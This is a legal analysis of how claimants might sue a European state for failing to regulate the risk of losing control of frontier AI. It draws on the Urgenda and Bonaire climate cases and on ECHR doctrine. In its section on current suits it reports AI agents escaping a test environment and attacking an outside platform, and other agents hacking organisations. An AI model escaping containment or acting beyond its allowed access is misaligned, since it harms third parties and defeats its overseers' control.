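# Suing a state for failing to protect people from AI risk: court routes compared

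## What a suit against state inaction needs before a court will hear it

People who think their government is failing to protect them from a serious danger can sometimes sue it, asking a judge to find the inaction unlawful and, usually, to order the government to do more. Climate campaigners have used this kind of lawsuit the most. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. According to *Litigating the Climate Emergency*, this was the first case to establish that climate inaction violates internationally recognised human rights. In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held part of the country's climate statute unconstitutional.

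Some people now have a similar complaint about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are particularly concerned about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. If their state has done little about this, they might use the climate cases as a template, but many of those suits ended because courts declined to hear them, before any decision on who was right.

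### Five requirements

The claimant needs a competent court, meaning one with the power to hear this kind of dispute. Many European countries have several kinds of court. Civil courts hear disputes between private parties and, in some countries, claims against the state. Administrative courts review what ministries and agencies do. A constitutional court, where there is one, tests legislation against fundamental rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, but only after the applicant has tried the national courts, a rule called exhaustion of remedies. Many constitutional courts have a similar rule.

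The claimant also needs a cause of action, which is a legal ground for asking a court for a decision. Believing that the government is reckless is not enough. In tort, the claimant argues that the state has breached a duty of care, much as a careless driver does. In a constitutional complaint, a person alleges before a constitutional court that public authority has violated their fundamental rights. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body's act or refusal to act is lawful. Human rights treaties can also supply a ground. If a treaty provision has direct effect in a country, a national court can apply it without an implementing statute. Otherwise, the claimant needs a statute that brings the treaty into national law.

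Standing rules determine who may bring a given claim. Most European legal systems bar the *actio popularis*, a suit brought on behalf of the public by someone whom the problem does not specially affect, unless a statute allows it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has a similar requirement, called victim status, under which the alleged violation must affect the applicant personally. These rules work well when a factory poisons one village. They are harder to satisfy when a danger threatens everyone about equally, as loss of control of AI would, because nobody can show a special injury.

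A suit needs something to challenge. Courts are used to reviewing a permit, a refusal or a statute, and inaction may leave no such document. A legislative omission is complete when the legislature has passed no law on a matter and partial when it has passed an inadequate one. A partial omission at least gives judges a text to review. But according to *Cases against governments and legislatures to achieve higher greenhouse gas reduction*, a court that strikes down a weak climate law does not automatically oblige anyone to write a stronger one. That duty has to come from another source, such as a statute, the constitution or human rights norms. Where no law exists, the claimants have to ask for an order to enact one, which is about the most intrusive order a court can give a parliament.

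Finally, the judges must accept that the question is a legal one, a requirement lawyers call justiciability. Many judges think elected politicians should decide how much risk from a new technology a country should accept, and at what cost to its industry. Claimants reply that their case concerns a right, and that courts exist to enforce rights. The Dutch and German courts accepted this argument for climate change. In the United States, a federal appeals court in 2020 ordered the dismissal of *Juliana*, a climate suit by young people against the federal government, and in effect told them to take their case to the political branches or the voters. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, but the appeals court ordered dismissal again in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

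In practice the requirements overlap. In *Juliana*, for instance, the appeals court ruled in 2020 that the plaintiffs lacked standing because a court could not give them the remedy they wanted.

### The duty to protect life

A state's failure to act is unlawful only if it had a duty to act, so a suit over inaction must first identify that duty. In Europe the usual source is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), whose Article 2 protects life and whose Article 8 protects private and family life. Both articles require the state to take steps to protect these rights as well as refrain from violating them. The Strasbourg court set out the best-known test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), after a teacher who had become fixated on a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. A state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to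 the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes, and did not take the steps within their powers that one could reasonably expect. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people, the court applied Article 2 to dangerous activities more generally and held that states must have rules to license and supervise them. This duty is closer to what an AI claimant would want than a duty to protect identified people. Climate claimants have already used Articles 2 and 8 against a diffuse danger. Preston (2025), in *Current Trends in Climate Litigation*, recounts how the Hague Court of Appeal found in 2018 that the Dutch state had breached its duty of care under both articles. AI claimants would have difficulty with the word "immediate" in the *Osman* test. If it means "soon", they need a forecast that many experts would dispute. The test would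 be easier to meet if "immediate" means that the danger bears directly on the people concerned, whenever it may arrive.

### The test claim

We can compare the routes by putting one imaginary lawsuit through all of them. In this test claim, a foundation and three named residents of a European country sue their state, arguing that it has no adequate binding rules to protect them from loss of control of frontier AI. They rely on the right to life and ask the court to declare that the state is acting unlawfully and to order it to act.

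Each part of the claim bears on procedure. The claim has two kinds of claimant because some legal systems let associations sue and others allow only individuals. The claimants use the word "adequate" because almost every European government has at least some AI rules, so they will often be challenging a partial omission. They ask for a declaration as well as an order because a court that thinks it should not give orders to a legislature may still be willing to declare the law deficient.

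The sections on each route assume that the claimants have proved the risk. This favours the claimants, since a real government would probably attack the evidence first, but without the assumption every route might fail for the same reason and the comparison would be useless. The discussion of the complaint over the CERN particle collider covers how to prove a disputed catastrophe, including the use of recent AI incidents as evidence and the scholarly argument that states already have a duty to regulate AI. Even if the risk is proved, some courts will require proof that loss of control endangers these three residents more than their neighbours, which proof of a general danger to life does not provide.

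### Suits so far

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of anyone suing a state for failing to protect people from AI risk, though a filing in a lower court could have escaped notice. The closest case is from India, where an advocate, Narendra Kumar Goswami, asked the Supreme Court to make the national government set up an expert committee on binding AI guidelines, publish impact assessments of the AI systems it uses, and take steps towards legislation on the state's development and use of AI. On 13 August 2026 the judges disposed of the petition without an opinion on its merits and told Goswami to send it to the government as a set of suggestions. According to Press Trust of India's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026), they said "We are not experts" and that the matter was technical and belonged to the "policy domain". The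 same court also turned away a petition for protection against manipulation by algorithms. Roy's *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation* reports that the judges thought the matter was of great importance but still one for the government.

Goswami's petition was mostly about the state's own use of AI, so it is an imperfect precedent for the test claim, but it does show where such a claim can fail. The obstacle was justiciability. Standing was not a problem because India allows public interest litigation, in which a person can sue on the public's behalf without a personal injury.

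Elsewhere, people have sued AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes a legal practice that brings product liability, consumer protection and wrongful death claims, starting with a 2024 case against the chatbot company Character.AI. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is by a plaintiff who spent two years trying to get Hawaii's legislators to create an Office of AI Safety, then sued OpenAI rather than the state.

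The most ambitious of these suits was filed on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best at the date of filing, and another against letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The plaintiffs raise the same fears as the test claim. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote the companies' own executives on the possible end of humanity and argue that the developers have no reliable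 way to control their systems.

Their cause of action is much more ordinary. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits list five such practices, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. The nonprofits must still establish standing, which under this statute requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups argue that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. The California Supreme Court accepted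 this type of argument from a doctors' association in 2023, even though it sounds contrived. By mid-November no judge had ruled on the nonprofits' case.

Four days after the nonprofits, on 16 November, California sued OpenAI in the same court. Attorney General Rob Bonta's case centres on an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, about 700 agents were involved and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed 27 to the public. The legal grounds are again unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, penalties of $2,500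 per violation from each defendant, and orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Other American states have also sued. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight more states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In all these cases the government is the plaintiff.

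Little in the California filings would carry over to a suit against a state for failing to act. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices, and a California appeal court held in 2005, in a dispute over a public milk board's advertisements, that a public body is not a "person" who can be sued under it. The companies are also accused of doing something, so a judge can order them to stop. Claimants suing a state for failing to regulate must first show that it has a duty to prevent what others do. American constitutional law offers them little help, because the US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. The European doctrine of positive obligations starts from the opposite position, which is the main reason to consider bringing the test claim in Europe. The order sought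 would also be broader. An injunction against OpenAI binds one company, whereas an order to regulate frontier AI would require a government, and perhaps a parliament, to make law for everybody.

### The rules a European government would cite

A European government would begin by pointing to existing rules. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess. The European Commission has been able to enforce these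 duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny relays, but legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. One likely reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a model can escape during a test. The government would also cite the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and commits its parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention would help the government less, because it binds only states that ratify it, leaves them considerable choice over how to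 deal with private companies, and provides for neither a court nor fines. With the AI Act in force, the claimants can hardly allege a complete omission and must argue that the existing rules are inadequate. The judges could then examine the Act, but a national court cannot strike down an EU regulation, and the government can add that enforcing these particular duties is the Commission's job and not its own.

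## Urgenda: a Dutch tort suit resting on European human rights

The Netherlands has no constitutional court, and Dutch law offers no special procedure for complaining that the state has failed to protect people. So in 2013 Urgenda, a foundation that campaigns for a more sustainable society, sued the state in the ordinary civil court in The Hague for doing too little about climate change. It relied on the Civil Code's general article on torts. Urgenda won there in 2015, on appeal in 2018 and in the Supreme Court in 2019. People suing over AI risk would probably look at this route first, partly because of that record and partly because it has few entry requirements.

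### Civil courts and the unlawful act

Dutch civil courts can hear claims against the state that no administrative court can take. In *Urgenda*, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) explained that the constitution gives civil courts jurisdiction over all claims so that they can always protect people when no other court does. But where a public body has taken a decision that someone can appeal, the administrative court has priority, and claimants who overlook this can lose before a judge considers their arguments. *Previous Dutch arms trade cases* (Bril, 2015) describes a 2002 suit in which 22 NGOs asked a civil judge to stop the flow of arms from and through the Netherlands to Israel. The judge accepted that they had an interest in challenging transit and re-export but declined to hear those claims, because the government's permissions were decisions that the NGOs should have appealed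 in the administrative court, where the deadline is six weeks. Urgenda did not have this problem because it challenged the country's climate policy as a whole, and there was no single decision to appeal.

Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, anyone who commits an unlawful act against another person is liable for it. An act or omission is unlawful if it infringes a right, breaches a statutory duty or violates unwritten standards of proper conduct, which lawyers often call a duty of care. In the leading case, *Kelderluik* (1965), a customer in an Amsterdam café fell through a cellar hatch that a Coca-Cola delivery man had left open. Since then Dutch judges have asked how likely people are to overlook a danger, how likely an accident is, how serious it could be and how hard it would be to prevent. The state owes duties under Article 6:162 like anyone else, and under Article 3:296 a judge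 can order it to perform them. Claimants who seek only an order can sue before any damage has happened.

Article 3:305a lets a foundation or association sue for other people whose interests are similar enough to combine. Urgenda sued on behalf of the current inhabitants of the Netherlands. Parliament tightened the conditions for such organisations in 2020, as the next section discusses with the Bonaire case.

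### Why the ECHR serves as a bill of rights

The Dutch constitution lists fundamental rights, but claimants cannot use them against a statute, because Article 120 bars judges from reviewing whether an Act of Parliament complies with the constitution. In 1989 the Supreme Court made clear that it thought a law on student enrolment violated legal certainty, but it applied the law anyway because of this ban. Politicians plan to relax the ban, and the next section also covers those plans.

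Treaties have a much stronger position than the constitution in Dutch courts. Under Article 93 of the constitution, treaty provisions whose content makes them "binding on all persons" take effect in Dutch law once the government has published them. Under Article 94, courts must set aside any statute that conflicts with such a provision. A Dutch court must therefore test a statute against the right to privacy in Article 8 ECHR, although it may not test it against the very similar right in the Dutch constitution. The ECHR covers most of the classic rights and has decades of case law, so Dutch lawyers use it much as German lawyers use their own constitution.

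A treaty provision is binding on all persons if it has direct effect. The Supreme Court set out its current test for direct effect in October 2014, in a case about smoking in cafés. The Netherlands had banned smoking in public places in 2008, but in 2011 it exempted cafés smaller than 70 square metres with no staff. An anti-smoking group, Clean Air Nederland, argued that the exemption violated Article 8(2) of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which obliges states to protect people from smoke in indoor public places. The court first looked for any sign that the parties to the treaty had meant to exclude direct effect. It found none, so it examined the content of the provision. A provision has direct effect if the result it requires is unconditional and precise enough for a court to apply as law, even if the state is free to choose the means. The court found that Article 8(2)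 met this test and prevailed over the conflicting national law, which made the exemption illegal.

Lower courts have found this test hard to apply. When Clean Air Nederland later challenged smoking rooms, the district court in The Hague held in September 2016 that the same Article 8(2) had no direct effect, according to a University of Groningen commentary. The appeal court disagreed in 2018. KHN (2018), the trade association for Dutch hotels, restaurants and cafés, then complained to the government that the judges had "very easily" found the provision sufficiently unconditional and precise. A court considered Article 5(3) of the same convention, on protecting health policy from the tobacco industry, too imprecise to apply. In a commentary on that ruling, the University of Groningen found it surprising that the judges had referred to Article 94 at all, since the complaint concerned the government's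 conduct and there was no statute to set aside.

That observation also applies to suits over inaction, where there may be no conflicting statute either. Even so, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on Articles 93 and 94 in *Urgenda* without setting aside any law.

### Three rulings on two legal grounds

In 2015 the district court held that Urgenda could not invoke Articles 2 and 8 of the ECHR directly, because a foundation has no life to lose and so could not meet Strasbourg's victim requirement in Article 34. The court also found no obligation that Urgenda could enforce in the constitution's article on the environment, the UN climate convention or EU climate law. It therefore decided the case on the unwritten duty of care, applying the cellar-hatch criteria to climate change and using the treaties as guides to how careful the state had to be. It ruled that the state had to reduce emissions, even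 though the Dutch share of the world total was small, because the possible consequences were so severe and so likely. Nearly 900 individuals had sued alongside Urgenda, and the court rejected their claims because they had no separate interest in an order that the foundation was already getting.

The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) confirmed the order on a different legal basis. As the Supreme Court later summarised it, the appeal judges held that Articles 2 and 8 of the ECHR have direct effect in the Netherlands, so residents can rely on them in a Dutch court, and Urgenda can do so on their behalf under Article 3:305a. The district court had been wrong to apply the Strasbourg rule, because national law determines who may sue in a national court. The judges then found a real threat that the current generation would face loss of life or disruption of family life. They no longer needed to derive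 a duty from unwritten standards, because failing to meet the ECHR's requirements was unlawful in itself.

The Supreme Court agreed in December 2019. In paragraph 5.6 of the judgment, it explained why it could decide the matter. Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution oblige Dutch courts to apply every ECHR provision that is binding on all persons. Since the Netherlands has accepted the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction, Dutch judges must also interpret those provisions as Strasbourg has, or use the same methods of interpretation. Strasbourg had not yet decided a climate case. The Supreme Court could have asked it for an advisory opinion under a new protocol, but did not, because the judges considered the answer clear enough and both parties wanted a judgment before the end of the year. The judges reasoned that the state would certainly have to act under Articles 2 and 8 of the ECHR if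 dangerous climate change were only a national problem. They held that the state still has this duty when the problem is global, but that each country only has to do "its part".

In reaching that conclusion, the court settled the ambiguity in the *Osman* test, at least for Dutch purposes. It held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if it will not materialise soon. The judges cited a Strasbourg case from Turkey about pollution that might appear only after twenty to fifty years. They also rejected the state's argument that Articles 2 and 8 offer no protection when a danger threatens much of the population rather than a specific group. A claimant in an AI case could use both points.

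The state also argued that Articles 2 and 8 protect individuals, so nobody could sue to enforce them on behalf of society at large. The Supreme Court replied in paragraph 5.9 that the residents' interests were similar enough to pool and that pooling them made legal protection more effective, especially in environmental cases. It found support in Article 13 ECHR, the right to an effective remedy, and in the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental groups access to the courts. The requirement that an applicant be a victim did not bar the suit, because it governs access to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Urgenda could not have complained there because it was not itself a potential victim, but Dutch residents were, and Dutch law let the foundation sue for them in the Dutch courts. The discussion of *KlimaSeniorinnen* covers how Strasbourg applies victim status to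 associations and individuals.

### The order and the political domain

The order required the state to cut annual greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020, but the government could choose the measures. The state's own policy was to contribute to a 20% cut across the EU. At the time of the appeal ruling, the projected Dutch reduction was 23%, with an uncertainty range of 19% to 27%. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the order as implemented, although the pandemic helped by reducing energy use in 2020.

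The state fought the order on constitutional grounds, arguing that a 25% cut would require new laws and that Dutch courts may not order anyone to legislate. This argument had support in case law. Bril recounts that in 1980 seventeen parties asked a civil judge to annul an export licence for three warships bound for Indonesia, and the judge refused to hear them because the case concerned a legislative measure.

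The Supreme Court of the Netherlands read the prohibition much more narrowly. It reasoned that judges must not decide for a legislature whether a law with a particular content is desirable, or indirectly bind third parties by dictating a law that applies to everyone. In its view, both objections arise only when a judge prescribes what a law should contain. A court may therefore declare that a public body is acting unlawfully by failing to legislate, and may order the state to achieve a goal even if that will in practice require new laws. This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for anyone challenging a failure to legislate.

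The state objected more broadly that reducing emissions involves political choices that judges should not make. The court agreed that these choices belong to government and parliament, which have wide discretion. Judges decide only whether the politicians have "remained within the limits of the law by which they are bound", including the ECHR. They must also show restraint, and can set a minimum obligation only in clear-cut cases. The court considered this a clear-cut case and called the situation exceptional, because the state itself acknowledged the danger and the urgent need for measures, and scientists and governments broadly agreed that countries like the Netherlands had to cut emissions by at least 25%.

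### Did the judges make policy through tort law?

Critics of *Urgenda*, including Dutch constitutional lawyers and politicians, have accused the courts of making climate policy under the name of tort law. The charge was easiest to make against the 2015 ruling, which took a standard that judges had developed for open hatches and similar hazards and used it to set a national emissions target that parliament had never voted for. The move to the ECHR weakened the charge somewhat, because the Netherlands chose to ratify the convention and the constitution requires courts to apply it. But the phrase "right to life" gives no more guidance on the right level of emissions in 2020 than "proper conduct" does. Some critics also see reliance on the convention as a way around Article 120 of the constitution, which bars judges from testing statutes against the constitution's own broad principles. It is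 not obvious that judges should have more freedom with the broad principles of a treaty.

That last point is weak, because Article 94 is as much a part of the constitution as Article 120. Langemeijer and Wissink (2019), the deputy procurator general and the advocate general who advised the Supreme Court, also considered whether the case was a political question of the kind American courts decline to answer. They recommended rejecting the state's appeal. Dutch law has no general doctrine that bars courts from political subjects. A judge who finds that the ECHR imposes a duty cannot decline to enforce it merely because the subject is controversial.

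The 25% figure is harder to defend. It came from a range of 25% to 40% in a 2007 report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, and the range applied to developed countries as a group. The state rightly said that the range was not binding, but the Supreme Court answered that a widely shared standard can still show what the ECHR requires. Successive climate conferences had referred to the range, and until 2011 the Dutch government had aimed for 30%. A minister had written to parliament in 2009 that a cut of 25% to 40% was necessary to stay on a credible track. The government later lowered its target without explaining why the lower figure was still responsible. The judges chose the lowest figure in the range and left any larger cut to politics. They turned an existing political commitment into a legal obligation, so this defence of the figure works only where such a commitment exists.

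### The nuclear-weapons suit of 2001

Eighteen years earlier, in December 2001, the Supreme Court had rejected a suit about another danger to everybody, nuclear weapons. An association of lawyers for peace and a foundation called Stichting Miljoenen zijn tegen ("millions are against") had asked the courts in 1992 to rule on the legality of using nuclear weapons and to prohibit their first use against civilians. They had also lost in the lower courts.

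The court rejected the claim in this case on narrower grounds than a general rule that defence is off limits to Dutch judges. According to Bril, the claimants failed mainly because they lacked a sufficiently concrete interest. That required "a real and concrete threat of the use of nuclear weapons", and the Dutch state had never used any. The court also declined to say in general terms when their use would be illegal. It followed the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 could not conclude that every conceivable use would violate international law. Self-defence and deterrence might justify some uses, and because such strategies are political, the state had to have broad discretion.

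Two peace groups sued again, arguing that the 2001 judgment was itself unlawful. They lost, but in 2010 the appeal court in The Hague said that the first use of strategic nuclear weapons on civilian targets is in principle incompatible with humanitarian law. Dutch judges are evidently willing to discuss the law of war, but much less willing to rule on a hypothetical situation or take over a strategic decision. Campaigners against American cruise missiles had met the same reluctance in the 1980s, when they lost a case arguing that stationing the missiles in the Netherlands raised the risk of a nuclear accident or war and so violated Dutch citizens' right to life under Article 2 ECHR.

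Urgenda's case differed because the Netherlands was emitting greenhouse gases every day, and the state agreed that they were dangerous. The court therefore did not have to guess at the circumstances of a future decision.

### The test claim in The Hague

A Dutch civil court would very probably hear the test claim. The foundation and the three residents would sue in the district court in The Hague over the state's general failure to protect people from loss of control. They would have to keep the complaint general, because if they first asked a regulator to act against a particular company and it refused, the refusal would be a decision that they could challenge only in the administrative court.

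The foundation would be the main claimant. Loss of control threatens all residents in much the same way, which makes their interests easy to pool under Article 3:305a, though it would weaken a claim under rules that require a special injury. The state could object that the Supreme Court relied partly on the Aarhus Convention, which covers the environment and would not help an AI group. But the court's other reasons do not depend on the subject, and Article 3:305a is not confined to environmental cases. The foundation would also have to satisfy the stricter admissibility rules in force since 2020. The three residents would add little, because a court that followed the 2015 ruling would dismiss their claims for lack of a separate interest.

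The claimants would rely on Articles 2 and 8 ECHR, which have direct effect in the Netherlands, and plead the unwritten duty of care as an alternative. The cellar-hatch criteria suit AI reasonably well, because they let a court give considerable weight to an unlikely harm if it would be extreme and precautions are cheap. The Council of Europe's AI convention would be a poor basis for the claim. It gives states leeway over private companies, so it would probably fail the 2014 test for direct effect, as the tobacco convention's Article 5(3) did. Judges might still use the AI convention to interpret the ECHR.

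EU law would be a bigger obstacle for claimants in an AI case than it was for Urgenda. In the climate case, the Dutch state relied on an EU target, and the Supreme Court answered that EU climate rules leave member states free to do more. The AI Act gives them less freedom because it harmonises the rules for a single market, and its preamble rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them. The state could therefore argue that EU law forbids the rules the claimants want. The claimants would have to concentrate on what the Act leaves open, perhaps research and testing before a model reaches the market, or on measures that restrict nobody, such as preparing for an AI emergency.

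The state would add that the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies. A similar argument failed in *Urgenda* because every tonne of carbon dioxide uses up part of a limited global budget, so that "no reduction is negligible". AI risk has no such budget, and a Dutch rule might achieve nothing if developers worked elsewhere. The Netherlands does have unusual influence through ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced AI chips. But a suit for stricter export controls on those machines would face both obstacles from the arms cases, because judges defer to the government on export policy as a matter of foreign policy, and challenges to individual licences belong in the administrative court.

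The 2001 judgment would matter even if the claimants left exports out of their claim. The state would argue that loss of control, like the use of nuclear weapons, is hypothetical, and that the foundation has no concrete interest in a ruling about it. This objection should fail against the test claim, which assumes that the risk is proved, but it could end a real suit early. The claimants could reply that Dutch courts have since recognised risks that are decades away, and that AI agents have already escaped from test environments.

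How much a court could grant would depend on how the claimants worded their demand. A demand for a licensing law with specified thresholds would fail, because a judge would have to write the legislation. In the test claim, the claimants seek a declaration that the state is acting unlawfully and an order to act, and the Supreme Court has approved both kinds of relief in principle. To obtain the order, they would need a goal that a judge could state and later check, but governments have not agreed on an AI equivalent of the 25% emissions cut in Urgenda (see the discussion of the CERN complaint). Without a number, the claimants could rely on the Supreme Court's holding that a state must pursue a diligent policy and, in some circumstances, explain why that policy is sufficient. If the Dutch government could not explain how its policy would prevent a loss of control over AI, a judge could declare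 the policy inadequate and let the government decide how to fix it.

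## The Bonaire case: who may sue for the public in the Netherlands

When Urgenda sued in 2013, a Dutch foundation needed little more than suitable articles of association and an attempt at talks with the defendant to sue on other people's behalf. The conditions have been stricter since 2020, and the foundation in the test claim would have to meet them. Greenpeace's suit over Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, is a good guide to how they apply in suits against the state. The court admitted Greenpeace, which went on to win, but did not admit eight islanders who had sued alongside it.

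### The collective-action act of 2020

The Act on the Settlement of Mass Damage in Collective Actions (WAMCA, after its Dutch initials) took effect on 1 January 2020. Its main purpose was to let organisations claim damages for large groups, such as car buyers or shareholders. Article 3:305a of the Civil Code had previously ruled out such claims. To avoid attracting people looking for easy money, Parliament also tightened the admissibility rules. These rules apply to everyone who sues under Article 3:305a, including campaigners who want a change of policy and no money.

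As before, the people concerned must have similar interests, and the organisation's articles must commit it to defending those interests. It must also be sufficiently representative, which depends on its supporters and on the size of the claims it brings for them. The act sets no minimum number of supporters.

The organisation needs a supervisory board, a way for the people it represents to influence its decisions, relevant experience, and a website that shows, among other things, its annual reports and what its directors earn. It also needs enough money to run the case and enough control over the claim to prevent an outside funder from running it. Its directors may not use it to make a profit. The claim must have a close connection with the Netherlands, which is obvious when Dutch residents sue the Dutch state.

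For campaigners, the most important provision is the sixth paragraph of Article 3:305a. It allows a judge to waive the requirements on the supervisory board, participation, funding, the website and experience if the suit has an idealistic purpose and very little money is at stake. The organisation then cannot claim damages. The judge cannot waive the ban on profit, the connection with the Netherlands or representativeness, although judges tend to apply the representativeness requirement more loosely to campaign groups than to organisations that want compensation.

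Before suing, the organisation must try to reach an agreement with the defendant. A letter that states the demand and allows two weeks for a reply is enough. The organisation must enter the case in a public register within two days of serving the summons. Other organisations then have three months to bring their own claim over the same events, and the court can extend this by another three months.

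If several organisations come forward, the judge appoints the most suitable one as exclusive representative to conduct the case for the whole group. According to a ministry note on the government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen, the court must decide on admissibility before it considers the substance, and people can opt out of the result. Opting out is useful to someone who would rather sue individually for compensation, but it achieves almost nothing in a suit about climate or AI policy, because that person would still live under the same rules as everybody else.

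### Greenpeace and the eight islanders

Bonaire, a special municipality of the Netherlands, has about 26,000 inhabitants. According to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, the future claimants wrote to the Dutch government in May 2023 asking for talks on stronger policies and more money to prepare the island for climate change. On 11 January 2024 Greenpeace Netherlands and eight residents sued. Like Urgenda, they relied on the Civil Code's article on unlawful acts and on Articles 2 and 8 ECHR. They also invoked Article 14 ECHR, which bans discrimination, the Aarhus Convention's procedural guarantees and the right to culture in a UN human rights covenant. They argued that the state had to do its fair share to cut emissions and protect the islanders from warming that was already happening. They pointed out that Bonaire lacked the large, long-term protection programmes that the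 European part of the country had.

On 25 September 2024, the district court in The Hague ruled on admissibility and accepted Greenpeace as a representative organisation acting in the collective interest. It rejected the eight residents as claimants because Greenpeace's claim already covered their interests and because they had not shown that they were personally and directly affected in a way that justified separate claims.

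The second reason resembles Strasbourg's victim status requirement, which does not govern access to Dutch courts. The Dutch Civil Code has its own requirement that anyone who sues must have a sufficient interest, and people who would gain nothing beyond what an organisation is already demanding have difficulty meeting it. The same court had used this reasoning in 2015 against Urgenda's nearly 900 co-claimants, and in 2021 against more than 17,000 people who had joined the environmental group Milieudefensie in suing Shell. The Bonaire residents had a much better case for separate treatment than either group, because they live on a small, poor island that climate change is hitting early. If they could not sue alongside an organisation, ordinary members of the public have little chance of doing so.

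### The judgment of January 2026

Greenpeace won on 28 January 2026. According to the Dutch judiciary's summary, *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, the judges showed restraint because the state has some leeway in this area. They applied the framework for climate cases that the Strasbourg court set out in *KlimaSeniorinnen* in 2024, and assessed the state's efforts as a whole, both to cut emissions and to prepare for climate change.

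The court found that Dutch law on emissions fell short of minimum standards that countries had agreed at the UN. The Climate Act set a non-binding target of cutting emissions 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and the Netherlands had a less than 5% chance of reaching it with the measures then proposed. The government had no concrete plans for 2030 to 2050. It also had not stated how much the country would still emit, or how that amount related to the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

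The state had known for three decades that Bonaire was particularly vulnerable, but it took no concrete steps towards a coherent policy for the island until after a recommendation in 2023. The court considered those steps appropriate but late. It also found that the state discriminated against the islanders by protecting them later and less systematically than other Dutch people, although climate change would affect the islanders sooner and more severely. Van Gestel and Sybesma's *Staat discrimineert burgers Bonaire bij bescherming tegen klimaatverandering* (2026), a commentary in a Dutch law journal, focuses on this inequality.

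The court found that the state had violated Articles 8 and 14 ECHR and Article 1 of Protocol 12, a general ban on discrimination that, unlike Article 14, does not depend on another convention right. Greenpeace had also invoked the right to life in Article 2, but the court did not list it among the violations. People bringing the test claim would therefore be wise to plead Article 8 as well. They could not reuse the discrimination argument, because loss of control threatens all residents and the state protects them all to the same degree.

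The court gave the state eighteen months to put binding emission targets for the whole economy into national legislation, including interim targets for the years up to 2050, when net emissions must be zero. The state must also make clear how much the country may still emit, and by 2030 it must draw up and carry out an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire. This order comes closer to dictating what a law should contain than the one in *Urgenda*, where the Supreme Court let the government choose how to reach a percentage cut in emissions. The Bonaire judges did not write the rules themselves, and a minister acknowledged in answers to parliament, published on Officiële bekendmakingen, that the judgment leaves the state some choice in how to carry it out.

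### The state's appeal

On 10 April 2026 the climate minister, Stientje van Veldhoven, told parliament that the state would appeal. Her letter, Rijksoverheid's *Hoger beroep Klimaatzaak Greenpeace Bonaire* (2026), gives the cabinet's reasons. The cabinet had doubts about the legal framework the court used and the obligations it derived from decisions of UN climate conferences. It also thought that national targets should not include international aviation and shipping, because specialised UN agencies regulate those emissions. An internal memo that accompanied the letter adds a reason the letter omits, which is that the judgment might affect other lawsuits and policy areas. AI could be one of those areas.

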